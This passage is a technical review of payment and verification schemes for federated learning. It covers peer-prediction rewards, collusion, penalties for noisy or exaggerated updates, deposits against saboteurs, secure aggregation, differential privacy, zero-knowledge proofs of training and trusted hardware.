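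An older rule, Correlated Agreement, uses everyone's reports to estimate which pairs of answers tend to occur together, then rewards those pairs. It gives a client that reverses every label the same score as an honest one, because reversed labels are just as predictable. KFCA skips the estimate and rewards only identical answers. This works when identical answers occur together more often than chance and different answers less often. But if clients often confuse two kinds of pneumonia, so that one kind from one client tends to go with the other kind from its peer, they could earn more by agreeing to report both kinds as one. With only two possible answers, KFCA works as long as each client is right more than half the time.

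### Tests of KFCA

Witt and colleagues first compared KFCA's rewards with exact Shapley values for ten clients holding handwritten digits. The clients' datasets were similar, differed in digits or size, or had up to 20% wrong labels or added noise. On average, KFCA came closer to the Shapley values than Correlated Agreement did and took far less computing time. But they didn't compare it with a rule that pays every client the same. Such a rule would look accurate whenever the clients' true contributions were nearly equal, as they should be when the clients hold similar data.

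In one test, five clients trained a model on 672 images to detect missing components on circuit boards. KFCA paid less to a client with poor data and gave the other four similar rewards. The task was realistic, but the test was very small and none of the clients was trying to cheat.

The most detailed tests involved language models for general use, finance, medicine and programming. Clients trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model. Witt and colleagues then compared an honest client's update with various dishonest ones over ten rounds:

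| What the client sends | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its real update | 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the field |
| The real update with every sign reversed | −0.37 to −0.46 |
| Zeros or random numbers | 0 |
| The real update with a quarter of the values replaced at random | About half the honest reward |
| The real update with half the values replaced | About a quarter of the honest reward |
| Its own update from an earlier round | Less than the honest reward, and less the older the update |

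No strategy earned more than honesty, but the clients had similar data and the peer used for comparison was always honest. The rewards also ignore costs, so a client that avoids the cost of training by sending an old update may still have a higher net payoff than an honest client.

The incentive is weaker when clients' data differ more. Witt and colleagues also divided handwritten digits very unevenly among five clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Clients still earned more by being honest than by reversing the signs, but the honest reward was only 0.039. If training costs 2, the server would have to pay more than 51 per unit of reward to make training worthwhile, compared with just over 6 when the reward is 0.32.

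### Copying and collusion

Witt and colleagues prove that if a minority of clients all reverse or swap labels in the same way, they earn less than honest clients. The proof covers strategies in which a client trains, sees an answer and then decides what to report. It doesn't cover clients who agree on answers without training.

The table extends the earlier example to a federation in which 40% of the clients collude. The honest clients are still right 90% of the time, and positive and negative signs are equally common.

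| What the 40% do | Their average reward | Honest clients' average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Train, then reverse every sign | −0.064 | 0.064 |
| Send the same random list of signs | 0.200 | 0.192 |
| Copy the last change to the shared model, which has 80% of the signs right | 0.344 | 0.288 |

Two clients with the same random list always match on the same question and match by chance on different ones, so they earn 0.5 from each other. They earn nothing from honest clients, but here they come out slightly ahead without doing any training. When honest rewards are as low as 0.039, a group of about 7% of clients is enough. One client with many accounts could do the same. Witt and colleagues suggest that a blockchain-based system could require a deposit for each account or admit only known members.

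A client can also gain by copying on its own. If it sends back the last change to the shared model and 80% of the signs are still right, its score is 0.24, compared with 0.32 for an honest client. At a price of 10 per unit and a training cost of 2, the copier makes a profit of 2.4 because it skips training, while the honest client makes 1.2. The copier earns more even before costs if more than 90% of the signs are right, which is possible because the shared change averages out individual clients' errors.

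If every client copies the last change, they all match perfectly and earn 0.5 each. This equilibrium pays more than honest training, but the model learns nothing new. KFCA's theory doesn't rule this out because it assumes that a client that makes no effort has no information. A federated client always has some, because the server sends it the shared model.

The same weakness applies when clients label public inputs, because they can run the shared model on the inputs instead of training their own. Clients who never communicate can also make identical errors if they all label their data with the same commercial AI model. The server can't distinguish their agreement from agreement based on careful work.

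### Effort that varies

KFCA's theory also treats effort as all or nothing. If clients train on each question with some probability, a client's reward is proportional to its own probability multiplied by its peer's, so two clients who each train half the time earn a quarter of the honest reward. At a price of 10 and a cost of 2, training is worthwhile only if the peer trains more than 62.5% of the time. This gives two equilibria, one in which everyone trains and one in which nobody does.

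The theory leaves out degrees of care, but the formula rewards them. If a client's peer is right 90% of the time, the client raises its reward from 0.24 to 0.32 by improving its own accuracy from 80% to 90%. At a price of 10 per unit of reward, the extra care pays if it costs less than 0.8.

*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* treats effort as continuous and defines it as collecting records of the classes that a client lacks. The server publishes the mix of labels it wants. A client's distance from that mix is half the sum of the absolute differences between its share of each class and the target share, which the paper calls the Wasserstein distance. If the server wants equal numbers of clear scans and tumours and a client has 90% clear scans, its distance is 0.4. The payment rises as the client's distance falls, but it also depends on the distance of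 a randomly chosen peer.

Under certain conditions, these payments lead to a Nash equilibrium in clients' effort levels. If collecting data costs too much, no client takes part. In the experiments, clients' utilities stayed stable during training, and a client that moved away from its best effort level earned less. The utilities were calculated with the payment formula, so the results check the formula rather than how real clients would behave.

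The scheme borrows from peer prediction but still needs reference data, because it assumes that the server has a validation set and the target mix. It also doesn't specify how a federated server would verify a client's label mix. The theory justifies the payment as a stand-in for the gap between two clients' errors on the validation set, where a smaller gap earns more. If the server measured that gap directly, two clients that both returned the model unchanged would have no gap and earn the maximum.

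### What only one client knows

A clinic that treats only a rare disease would do badly under that scheme. If the disease makes up 1% of the target mix, the clinic's distance is 0.99, almost the maximum. Clinton and colleagues' mechanism would also tend to penalise the clinic, because it assumes that all clients' records come from the same source.

KFCA has the same problem. Suppose a tenth of the public scans show a disease that only one clinic recognises. The clinic is right 90% of the time on all scans. The other clients are also right 90% of the time on ordinary scans, but they are wrong 90% of the time on scans showing the disease. The clinic earns 0.256 by reporting honestly, but it would earn 0.32 if it made the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. Some other schemes go further and penalise clients directly for sending updates far from the average.

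If one client has seen only one class and its peer has seen only another, neither can confirm the other's answers and both earn nothing. Witt and colleagues acknowledge this extreme case and regard it as a limit on every method that lacks ground truth.

Waggoner and Chen's impossibility proof relies on a similar case. If a participant knows something that nobody else does, the others' reports can't depend on it, so a payment based on those reports can't make the participant strictly better off for revealing it unless the payment rule already accounts for who knows what.

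Waggoner and Chen also show that simple agreement games can elicit what the players know in common. In one such game, the ESP Game, two strangers see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. Players had labelled more than 100 million images by the time the paper was written. Two players looking at a photo of a rare breed of dog will probably both type "dog", even if one of them knows the breed.

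## Clients who gain from damaging the model

A client that skips training harms the model only as a side effect. It benefits when the other clients train well, because it receives the shared model too. A client that competes with the others may want the model to be worse for them. If honest training took no effort, the client that skips it would have no reason to cheat, but the competitor would still send bad updates.

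Suppose ten banks train a fraud detector together. A bank that resends an old update saves some computing, but one that deliberately spoils its update may spend more effort than an honest bank, because fraudsters will go to its rivals if those rivals are easier to cheat.

### Why competitors add as much noise as they can

Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analyse such competitors in a very simple learning task. Each of N clients has its own estimate of the same unknown average and sends it to the server, which averages the estimates and returns the result. A client's reward is

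average squared error of the other clients' final estimates − λ × its own squared error,

where λ is how much the client cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors.

A client can add random noise to the estimate it sends, or shift the estimate in one direction. It knows what it changed, so it can remove the effect from the server's average, and the change harms only the other clients. They can defend themselves by relying less on the average and more on their own estimates.

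Suppose ten clients each have an estimate with an expected squared error of 1. If all are honest, the average has an error of 0.1. If one client adds noise with a variance of 1, the other nine have an error of 0.11 while its own stays at 0.1. Adding more noise increases the others' error further and still leaves the sender's unchanged. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium with a finite amount of manipulation. When the noise is finite, clients always benefit from giving the server's average some weight, and as long as its rivals do so, a client gains by adding more noise.

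They also consider a limit on the noise, for instance because a wild estimate would look suspicious. Every client then adds as much as the limit allows. For ten clients, their formula gives these results:

| Largest standard deviation of the noise | Extra weight each client gives its own estimate | Each client's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.92 |

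A client working alone has an error of 1, so with a limit of 10 the federation is hardly worth joining.

### A penalty for distance from the average

To make honesty worthwhile, the server charges each client C times the squared distance between its update and the average of all the updates. It then divides each client's penalty equally among the other clients, so the server keeps no money. The idea comes from peer prediction. If all the clients draw equally good data from the same source, an honest client pays nothing on average.

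The smallest C that works follows from comparing the gain and the cost. In the ten-client example, noise with a variance of 1 raises the rivals' average error by 0.01, which is the client's gain. It also raises the squared distance of the client's own update by 0.81 on average, and that of each rival's update by 0.01. The client gets the second amount back through its share of the rivals' penalties. Its net cost is 0.80 × C, which exceeds 0.01 if C is above 0.0125. In general, the condition is

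C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1).

Three clients need a C above 0.33, while 100 clients need only about 0.0001, because averaging over more clients dilutes each one's noise.

Under this condition, no client benefits from adding noise, whatever the other clients do. The guarantee against shifted estimates is weaker, because it assumes that nobody else shifts theirs. Suppose six of the ten banks agree to add 1 to their estimates. The average moves by 0.6, so the liars are 0.4 away from it and the four honest banks are 0.6 away. After the penalties and refunds, each liar receives 0.09 × C and each honest bank pays 0.13 × C. Dorner and colleagues expect the rule to withstand small coalitions but not large ones, and they don't prove that it withstands any.

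The rule also assumes that clients value money and accuracy on a common scale and that the server knows how much they care about their rivals' errors. If a bank cared ten times as much as the formula assumes, C would have to exceed 0.125 instead of 0.0125.

Honest clients with unusual data may have to pay. In the earlier example, three hospitals have average stays of 8, 4 and 6 days. If all three report honestly, the first two are 2 days from the overall average of 6 and the third matches it. The first two pay 2 × C each, and the third receives 4 × C. Dorner and colleagues warn that clients who expect their data to be unusual may not join, even though the model needs that data. They recommend using the scheme only with firms and keeping C as low as possible.

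### Penalties without money

If clients can't pay each other, the server can instead add noise to the estimate it sends each client. The variance of this noise is C times the squared distance between the client's update and the average, so it raises the client's expected error by the amount the client would otherwise have paid. Like accuracy shaping, this uses the model as the reward.

Honest updates also differ from the average by chance, so honest clients receive some noise too. With ten clients and C = 0.02, their error is about 0.118 instead of 0.1. A payment would have transferred the lost value to another client, but noise wastes it.

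The original theorem for this version was wrong. Dorner and colleagues found the error when they used a language model to try to formalize their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They had left out a necessary assumption, that each client gives the server's estimate at least a certain weight.

Without it, a client can ignore the server's estimate and rely only on its own data. The server's noise then can't affect it, so it can send updates with unlimited noise. Suppose C is 0.02 and the client cares as much about raising its rivals' average error as about lowering its own. Ignoring the server raises its own error by 0.88, from about 0.12 to 1. If it also adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, its rivals' average error rises by about 0.98, which outweighs its own loss. More noise would bring a larger gain.

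Gaps like this are easy to miss. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing papers in Lean, mentions boundary cases and unstated assumptions among the details that authors overlook even after repeated proofreading.

The added assumption is restrictive when C is small. The table shows what the revised theorem requires for ten clients who care equally about their own and their rivals' errors.

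| C | Most weight a client may give its own estimate | Error if all are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 22% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.55 |

Dorner and colleagues point out that a larger C can bring the limit arbitrarily close to 100%, but honest clients then lose much of the benefit of working together. The version with payments doesn't need the assumption, because a client can't avoid a payment by ignoring the model.

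### Tests on handwriting and tweets

Real training takes many rounds, and a neural network doesn't satisfy the conditions of the proofs. Dorner and colleagues therefore simulated training on FeMNIST, a collection of characters written by 3,597 people, and on a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. Each writer was a client. In each of 10,650 steps, the server picked three clients at random and averaged their updates.

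A third of the clients formed a group that added noise, while the rest were honest. The group cared only about damaging the model, not about its own accuracy. The researchers calculated the group's payoff for different amounts of noise as the model's final error minus the group's net penalties. Without a penalty, the group gained from adding noise. As the penalty parameter C grew, the most profitable amount of noise fell, and it was close to zero when C was large enough.

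This is better evidence about incentives than most experiments with hostile clients provide, because the payments determine which behaviour is most profitable. But the clients could only add random noise, not push the model in a chosen direction or change their strategy during training. The proof for many rounds has the same limits.

Most honest clients paid little on FeMNIST. With everyone honest and the largest C tested, 90% of clients paid less than 0.006 on average over ten runs. Noise of size 9 raised the model's error by 0.042, and a C a quarter as large was enough to make that noise unprofitable. On the tweets, where noise did more harm, the server needed a larger C. At the largest value tested there, 90% of honest clients paid less than 0.034, while noise of size 5 raised the error by 0.079. On both datasets, the other 10% paid more, although they were honest too.

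### Honest aims and exaggerated updates

Clients can also gain from sending false updates without wanting to harm anyone, like the two hospitals that exaggerated their average stays. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues design a payment rule to discourage this.

In one example, four clients train a model with a single parameter. Their losses are lowest at 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third client's loss rises three times as fast as the others' as the parameter moves away from its preferred value. Honest training settles at 1.25. If the first client multiplies its updates by three, training settles at about 0.94. This lowers the first client's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third client's from 1.69 to 3.39, excluding a constant in each loss.

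Chakarov and colleagues charge clients for the size of their updates:

payment = C × (squared size of the client's update − average squared size of the others' updates).

These payments also sum to zero. Unlike the distance penalty, they don't depend on an update's direction, so a client doesn't pay for an update in an unusual direction if it is no larger than the other clients' updates.

In the example, once honest training has settled at 1.25, the four updates have sizes of 2.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 1.5. The first client receives 1.3 × C in that round, but would pay 48.7 × C if it tripled its update. The third client, though honest, pays 17.3 × C per round because the shared model suits it badly.

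The gain from exaggerating grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, while the payment grows with its square, so a slight exaggeration can still benefit the client. Chakarov and colleagues prove that if the others are honest, a client's best update differs from the truth by at most ε on average. The server can choose a smaller ε, but it must then raise C in inverse proportion.

Their upper limit on what an honest client pays rises as clients differ more in the size of their typical updates and in how much those updates vary. As printed, the limit seems to leave out the effect of ε. Since C is inversely proportional to ε, halving ε should double the part of the limit that comes from differences in data. A server that wants almost exact honesty from very different clients must therefore be ready to charge some honest ones heavily.

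The formula for C also gives impractically large payments when training runs for thousands of rounds. With the decreasing learning rate used in the convergence proof, the C for early rounds roughly doubles with every two rounds added to training. The doubling comes from a loose inequality in the proof, so the payments actually needed are probably much smaller.

The experiments support this, since a small constant C was enough. Chakarov and colleagues merged the clients of each dataset into three large ones and let one of them multiply its updates by up to 3. On FeMNIST and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, exaggerating benefited that client without the rule, but not with a large enough C. On tweets, it barely helped the client even without the rule. The results also held for federated averaging and for a server that takes the median of the updates instead of the mean.

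Neither payment rule deals with idle clients. The proof by Chakarov and colleagues doesn't cover clients that shrink their updates. If the first client in the example returned the model unchanged, its update would be zero and it would receive 7.6 × C instead of 1.3 × C. Under the distance penalty, an idle client is often closer to the average than an honest one late in training, because the average update is then close to zero while honest updates scatter around it. A server using either rule would also need to reward clients for contributing.

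### When the gain comes from outside

Competitors in these models care about the accuracy of the trained models, so the server can calculate a suitable penalty. A saboteur's gain usually comes from outside the federation, so the server cannot calculate a penalty this way.

Let R be the reward for an accepted update, c the cost of honest training, and B the saboteur's outside gain. Sabotage may also save some effort, worth s. The server catches a bad update with probability q, and a caught client loses its reward and a deposit D, if it has paid one. Suppose first that the server catches the saboteur only after the damage is done. The two payoffs are

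honest client: R − c

saboteur: (1 − q) × R − q × D + B − (c − s).

Honesty pays better if

q × (R + D) > B + s.

A mechanism deters a client from damaging the model only if the client's expected loss exceeds its outside gain plus any effort it saves. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a paper on collusion, traces this kind of comparison to the economist Gary Becker.

With Commey and colleagues' reward of 10 and cost of 2, an honest client makes 8. If a saboteur has an outside gain B of 50, saves no effort by sabotaging, and has paid no deposit, it makes 48 even if the server always catches it and withholds the reward. Their proof that poisoning is never profitable in effect sets B to zero.

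The server could raise the reward above 50, but it would have to pay the higher amount to every honest client in every round. A deposit above 40 has the same effect and goes back to honest clients.

The calculation changes if the server discards the bad update before it reaches the model, as Commey and colleagues' server does. The saboteur then gets the outside gain only when the server misses the update, and the condition becomes

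q × (R + D) > (1 − q) × B + s.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) makes the same distinction between gains that detection reverses and gains that it doesn't, for firms that lie about their supply chains. The table gives the value the deposit must exceed when R = 10, B = 50 and s = 0.

| Chance of catching the saboteur | Server catches it after the damage | Server discards the update in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | None |
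| 90% | 46 | None |
| 50% | 90 | 40 |
| 10% | 490 | 440 |

Future rewards can serve as a deposit if the server expels anyone it catches. With a profit of 8 per round and many rounds to go, a client risks losing far more than 50. The threat weakens as training nears its end. A client with five rounds left after the current one risks 10 in the current round and 40 in later rounds, or 50 in total. Expulsion also does little to deter a client that can return under another name.

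### Deposits in practice

Several systems that run federated learning on a blockchain require deposits from clients. In *BlockFLA* (2020), a client gets its deposit back when training ends. Any client may accuse another of planting a backdoor. If a check confirms the accusation, the accused loses its deposit to the others. Otherwise, the accuser loses its own. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a client whose update fails a cryptographic check loses half its stake. If detection is certain but late, the stake would have to exceed 80 to deter the gain of 50.

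*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) has clients stake tokens for the right to vote, and dishonest voters lose their stake if they are in the minority. Its proof that dishonest voting is unprofitable counts only tokens, so it leaves out any gains from outside the token system.

Some deposits aren't meant to deter poisoning. In *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), a client loses its deposit if it reserves a place and sends nothing, or sends a file that the server can't retrieve or use. A client that sends a poisoned update in the right format gets its deposit back, even if it earns no reward. Balla and Lalis say their system needs robust aggregation to deal with poisoning.

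Large deposits can drive away honest clients, because any test sometimes rejects good updates. Suppose the deposit is 90, the reward 10 and the cost 2. If the server wrongly rejects 5% of honest updates, an honest client expects to make 3 per round. If it rejects 10%, the client expects to lose 2 and will stay out. Clients with unusual data face the highest risk, and a small clinic may not have the money for a deposit. If forfeited deposits go to the other clients, as in BlockFLA, rivals also have a reason to make accusations, although they risk their own deposits.

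The distance penalty needs deposits too. A client that sends a very large update owes a large penalty, and it can refuse to pay if it hasn't deposited money in advance.

### What robust aggregation has to do

Robust aggregation can lower B, the gain from an undetected attack, by limiting the harm from bad updates the server misses. Suppose the server catches half of the bad updates and discards them in time. With a reward of 10 and no deposit, sabotage is unprofitable if B is below 10. If B is 50 under plain averaging, the aggregation rule has to reduce it to less than a fifth of that. A deposit of 20 would raise the threshold to 30.

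Limiting each update is not enough to make competitors honest. In Dorner and colleagues' model, clients who face a cap on noise all add the maximum. In their experiments, median aggregation reduced the harm from a given amount of noise, but clients could do as much damage as before by adding more. Penalties still made noise unprofitable when the server used the median, so the two methods work better together.

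Payments cannot deter a saboteur whose outside gain exceeds any deposit honest clients would accept, so the model has to stay accurate while the attack continues. Deposits can still help by reducing the number of attackers. Suppose 60 of 100 clients would gain a little from damaging the model and another ten would gain more than any acceptable deposit. Krum's guarantee covers at most 48 attackers, so it fails if all 70 attack. If a deposit deters the 60, the remaining ten are well within that limit, and the guarantee holds if the honest clients' data is similar.

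## Verifying data quality without seeing the data

A deposit, or any other payment that depends on quality, deters a bad client only if the server has a fair chance of catching that client. Federated learning lowers that chance by design because the records stay with the clients.

### Why invented data can earn the same reward

An argument with three premises suggests that no payment rule can solve the problem:

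1. The reward depends only on what the server receives.
2. A client can simulate data that produces messages with the same probability distribution as messages from real data.
3. Simulating the data costs the client less than collecting it.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, a client earns the same reward on average for real and simulated data under any rule, because the rule has the same inputs in both cases. If premise 3 also holds, the client that simulates makes more profit. In the three-hospital example, hospital A sends an update of +2 because its 100 patients stayed 8 days on average. A hospital that invents 100 records with an average of 8 days also sends +2.

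The match in premise 2 must also extend to any other information the server has. If the server holds a test set or other clients' updates, the simulated data must agree with them as often as real data would. A client that knows nothing about the patients will usually fail at this, which is why test sets and agreement scores can work. But every client receives the shared model, so every client knows something about the patients.

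Each remedy tries to make one of the premises false.

| Premise | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The reward depends only on what the server receives | Audits, which open some of the records, and deferred payment, which waits for evidence from the model's use |
| Simulated data can produce the same messages | Test sets and comparisons between clients, and signatures from trusted hardware or recording devices, which a simulator can't forge |
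| Simulating is cheaper than collecting | Data that costs nothing to collect, such as what a phone's owner types anyway |

Statistical checks on delivered data, such as the variance test in an auction, also give the server more information, but only because the records no longer stay local.

### When simulated data is as useful as real data

If the simulated records train the model as well as real ones would, their quality is the same by definition, and a server operator who pays for quality has no reason to pay less for them. The operator may still object because a contract or a regulator requires data from real patients. The operator could also run the simulator directly, in which case the data is worth only what the simulation costs.

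Simulated data is harmful when it matches everything the server holds but not the patients the model will later be used on. Suppose a clinic claims to have 1,000 scans of a disease that appears neither in the test set nor in any other client's data. It can invent the scans without contradicting any information the server has, and the model will then fail on real patients. Verification is therefore hardest for data that only one client has, which is the data the federation most needs.

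### Secure aggregation

Since updates can reveal private information, many federations use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the first round, the three hospitals' updates are 0.2, 0 and 0.6 after weighting by their shares of the records. Suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 3, and B and C on 7.

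| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +5 +3 | 8.2 |
| B | 0 | −5 +7 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.6 | −3 −7 | −9.4 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 0.8 but can't tell that B's value was 0. Real systems draw the masks from such a large range that a single message looks random.

Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates that most scores need, so the server can't test one client's model, compare the directions of updates, or apply Krum, a trimmed mean or KFCA. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) avoids the test set by measuring the variety of information in the last layer of each client's update, but the server still has to see that layer. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and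 colleagues, 2026), the server can prove to outsiders that it filtered out suspicious updates and averaged the rest correctly, but it sees every update. The paper leaves out secure aggregation because sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes a lot of computation.

Paying for participation remains easy, since *FedPoP* (2025) lets a client prove in about 0.06 seconds that it took part in a securely aggregated round. Such a proof can support a flat fee, though the usual weaknesses of flat fees still apply.

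### What the sums allow

In *Beyond Leave-One-Out: Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) look for scores that work under secure aggregation when a few organisations all take part in every round. Everyone sees the shared model before and after the round. A client also knows its own update, so it can add that update to the old model or subtract it from the new one. With nine clients there are 512 possible groups. Together, the clients can test 20 of them, namely the empty group, the full group, each client alone, and each group that leaves out one client. The server can test only the empty and full groups.

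Leave-one-out scores need nothing more, but only the client can calculate its own score. The server has to give the clients its test set and accept the results they report. A client can raise its score by falsely reporting that the model does badly without it.

They propose two new scores. The first, Fair-Private, averages what a client adds to everybody else and what it adds alone:

score of i = ½ × [v(all) − v(all except i)] + ½ × [v(i alone) − v(nobody)].

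The server then scales the scores so that they add up to the value of the model. Clients still evaluate themselves.

The second, Everybody-Else, gives client i a score based only on the other clients' reports. Each other client j reports two figures that show what everybody except j contributes:

report of j = ½ × [v(all) − v(j alone)] + ½ × [v(all except j) − v(nobody)].

Client i's score is the sum of these reports divided by (N − 1)², where N is the number of clients, and the server scales the scores as before. Client i belongs to every group in the sum, while each other client is missing from one, so the total gives slightly more weight to i's contribution than to any other client's.

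The paper gives an example with three clients. A adds nothing to any group, B always adds 1, and C always adds 2. The last column shows a further case in which A lies, reporting that its update alone gives a model worth the full 3 and that the model is worth 0 without that update.

| Client | Shapley value | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Either new score, if A lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
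| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

Everybody-Else rewards A although it contributes nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this in exchange for resistance to manipulation, and argue that real free-riders send noise rather than an empty update. But A's false report works equally well against both scores. Under Everybody-Else, it lowers the scores of B and C, and the scaling step then raises everyone's score, including A's, until the total is 3 again. The proof that no client can manipulate its own score covers only the scores before scaling. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower its rivals' scores, and suggest using a median or discarding unusual reports. With six clients holding brain scans, a single client's report accounted for between 13% and 31% of another client's score.

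Everybody-Else also pays almost equal shares in larger federations. When contributions simply add up, as in the example, a client's score is

[(N − 2) × total value + its own contribution] / (N − 1)².

With nine clients, one that contributes nothing gets 98% of the average score. The server could scale up the differences between scores before paying, but that would magnify the effect of false reports by the same factor.

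The experiments used photos and three collections of medical images, with nine clients whose data differed. They compared each score's ranking of the clients with the ranking by Shapley values, on a scale where 1 means the same order.

| Score | Match with round-by-round Shapley values | The same, with 15 clients | Match with Shapley values from full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.43 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
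| Fair-Private | 0.89 to 0.94 | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.97 |

Each range covers the four datasets. A score based on the direction of updates did much worse, at 0.21 or less with nine clients. In another test, the nine clients had between 0% and 100% random labels. Weighting their updates by either new score gave a better model than plain averaging, and almost as good a model as weighting by Shapley values.

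This is good evidence that sums contain enough information to rank honest clients. It is weaker evidence about payments, because the researchers shifted and rescaled all the scores before comparing their sizes. In these tests, clients trained on their true data and reported honestly. The method needs a test set that every client holds, so a client could train on it. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest building one from synthetic records that clients generate, but then clients would help create the test set used to set their pay.

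The server can also learn more if each client's update is hidden among fewer others. In the FedGT method, the server sees the sums of updates for several smaller groups. If nine clients formed three groups of three, the server could find the worst group, but each update would be hidden among three instead of nine.

### Noise that protects privacy

Clients can also protect themselves by adding random noise to their updates. Under local differential privacy, the noise must be large enough that changing the client's input changes the probability of any message by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise.

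The noise makes a careful client look careless. Suppose the server pays by KFCA, which compares the signs of clients' updates, and an honest client gets 90% of the signs right. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the size of the changes, it flips about 16% of the signs, and the client's accuracy drops to 77%. Its reward falls from 0.32 to 0.22, the same as that of a careless client that adds no noise and gets 77% of the signs right.

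There is also a more basic conflict. Local differential privacy guarantees that messages from any two inputs look alike, and one of those inputs may be invented. If payments are never negative, a client with invented data that adds the same noise expects at least e^−ε times the honest client's reward. For honesty to pay, the honest reward must therefore exceed

cost of honest work / (1 − e^−ε).

If each round of honest work costs 2, the reward must be above 3.2 when ε is 1 and above 21 when ε is 0.1, even with the best possible test. Privacy budgets add up over rounds, so paying once at the end lowers the total reward needed. Over 40 rounds with an ε of 0.1 each, separate payments would have to total about 840, while a single payment based on all 40 messages would have to be about 82.

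In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025) reward clients with tokens for using a larger ε, and clients need tokens to get the updated model. The server does not verify the ε that each client reports. Pagoti et al. concede that a client could overstate it, but think this unlikely because no money is involved and extra noise would harm the shared model. However, tokens have value to clients, and the paper's analysis assumes that one client's choice of ε hardly affects the model.

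### Proofs that the training took place

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the client first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one dataset without revealing the data. It then proves that it knows a dataset matching the commitment and that running the agreed training program on that dataset produces its update.

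This prevents a client from returning the model unchanged, guessing the next update from earlier ones, exaggerating its update, or claiming 1,000 records after committing to 100. But the client can still invent 1,000 records, commit to them and train on them correctly. The definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of decision trees, requires only that the prover know some dataset that leads to the model, so the patients in it don't have to be real.

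*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) recommends commitments and proofs as a protection against fake or low-quality data, but they only protect against data the client swaps in after committing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the truth in calling verification of training hollow without credible claims about the data.

The proofs also take a lot of computation for the models that matter. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the computing requirements of earlier systems, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives a figure for zkDL, which runs on graphics processors.

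| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Akgül and colleagues | One training step for an adapter | Small add-on to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
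| *ZK-HybridFL* | The model's result on ten test records | 3,600 parameters | 0.5 seconds on a graphics processor, 3.2 without |
| Liang and colleagues | A language model's error on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |

With Kaizen, a client that takes 100 training steps per round would need about a day to prove each round. With the adapter method, it would need 28 to 52 minutes. Checking a proof takes well under a second with either method.

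Liang and colleagues can handle far larger models because they prove nothing about the training. The trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses test text, and the trainer proves how well the model does on it. Their timings are sums of benchmarks for the main operations and exclude the commitment, which takes another two to three and a half minutes.

Such a proof could stop clients from misreporting their scores. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), a client commits to its model before receiving the test data, then proves the model's accuracy. If a client could also prove that the committed update is the one it added to the secure sum, A's lie in the example above would fail, but a fabricator with a good score would still get paid.

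Commitments also allow other checks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZKAudit lets an auditor request any calculation on the committed data and get a proven result. A server could use this to check that a client's records are all different, or that 10% of them carry the label "tumour", but not that those patients have tumours.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that this environment can issue a report containing a fingerprint of the program it runs, signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A server can check the signature to confirm which program ran.

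*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware on the clients. Its system, Sentinel, records the steps of the training program and monitors important values such as the loaded dataset, the learning rate and the model's parameters. The server discards any update whose record doesn't match the expected program. On Raspberry Pi computers this made training 9% to 20% slower, a far smaller slowdown than cryptographic proofs cause.

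In simulations with 100 clients, attackers tried to plant a backdoor by redirecting the program or replacing its results. The backdoor worked between 8% and 71% of the time under plain averaging and never under Sentinel. These attacks tamper with the running program, which Sentinel monitors, but a client that loads mislabelled data and trains on it normally leaves a record with no sign of tampering. Sentinel's threat model also excludes attacks on the sensors and other physical attacks.

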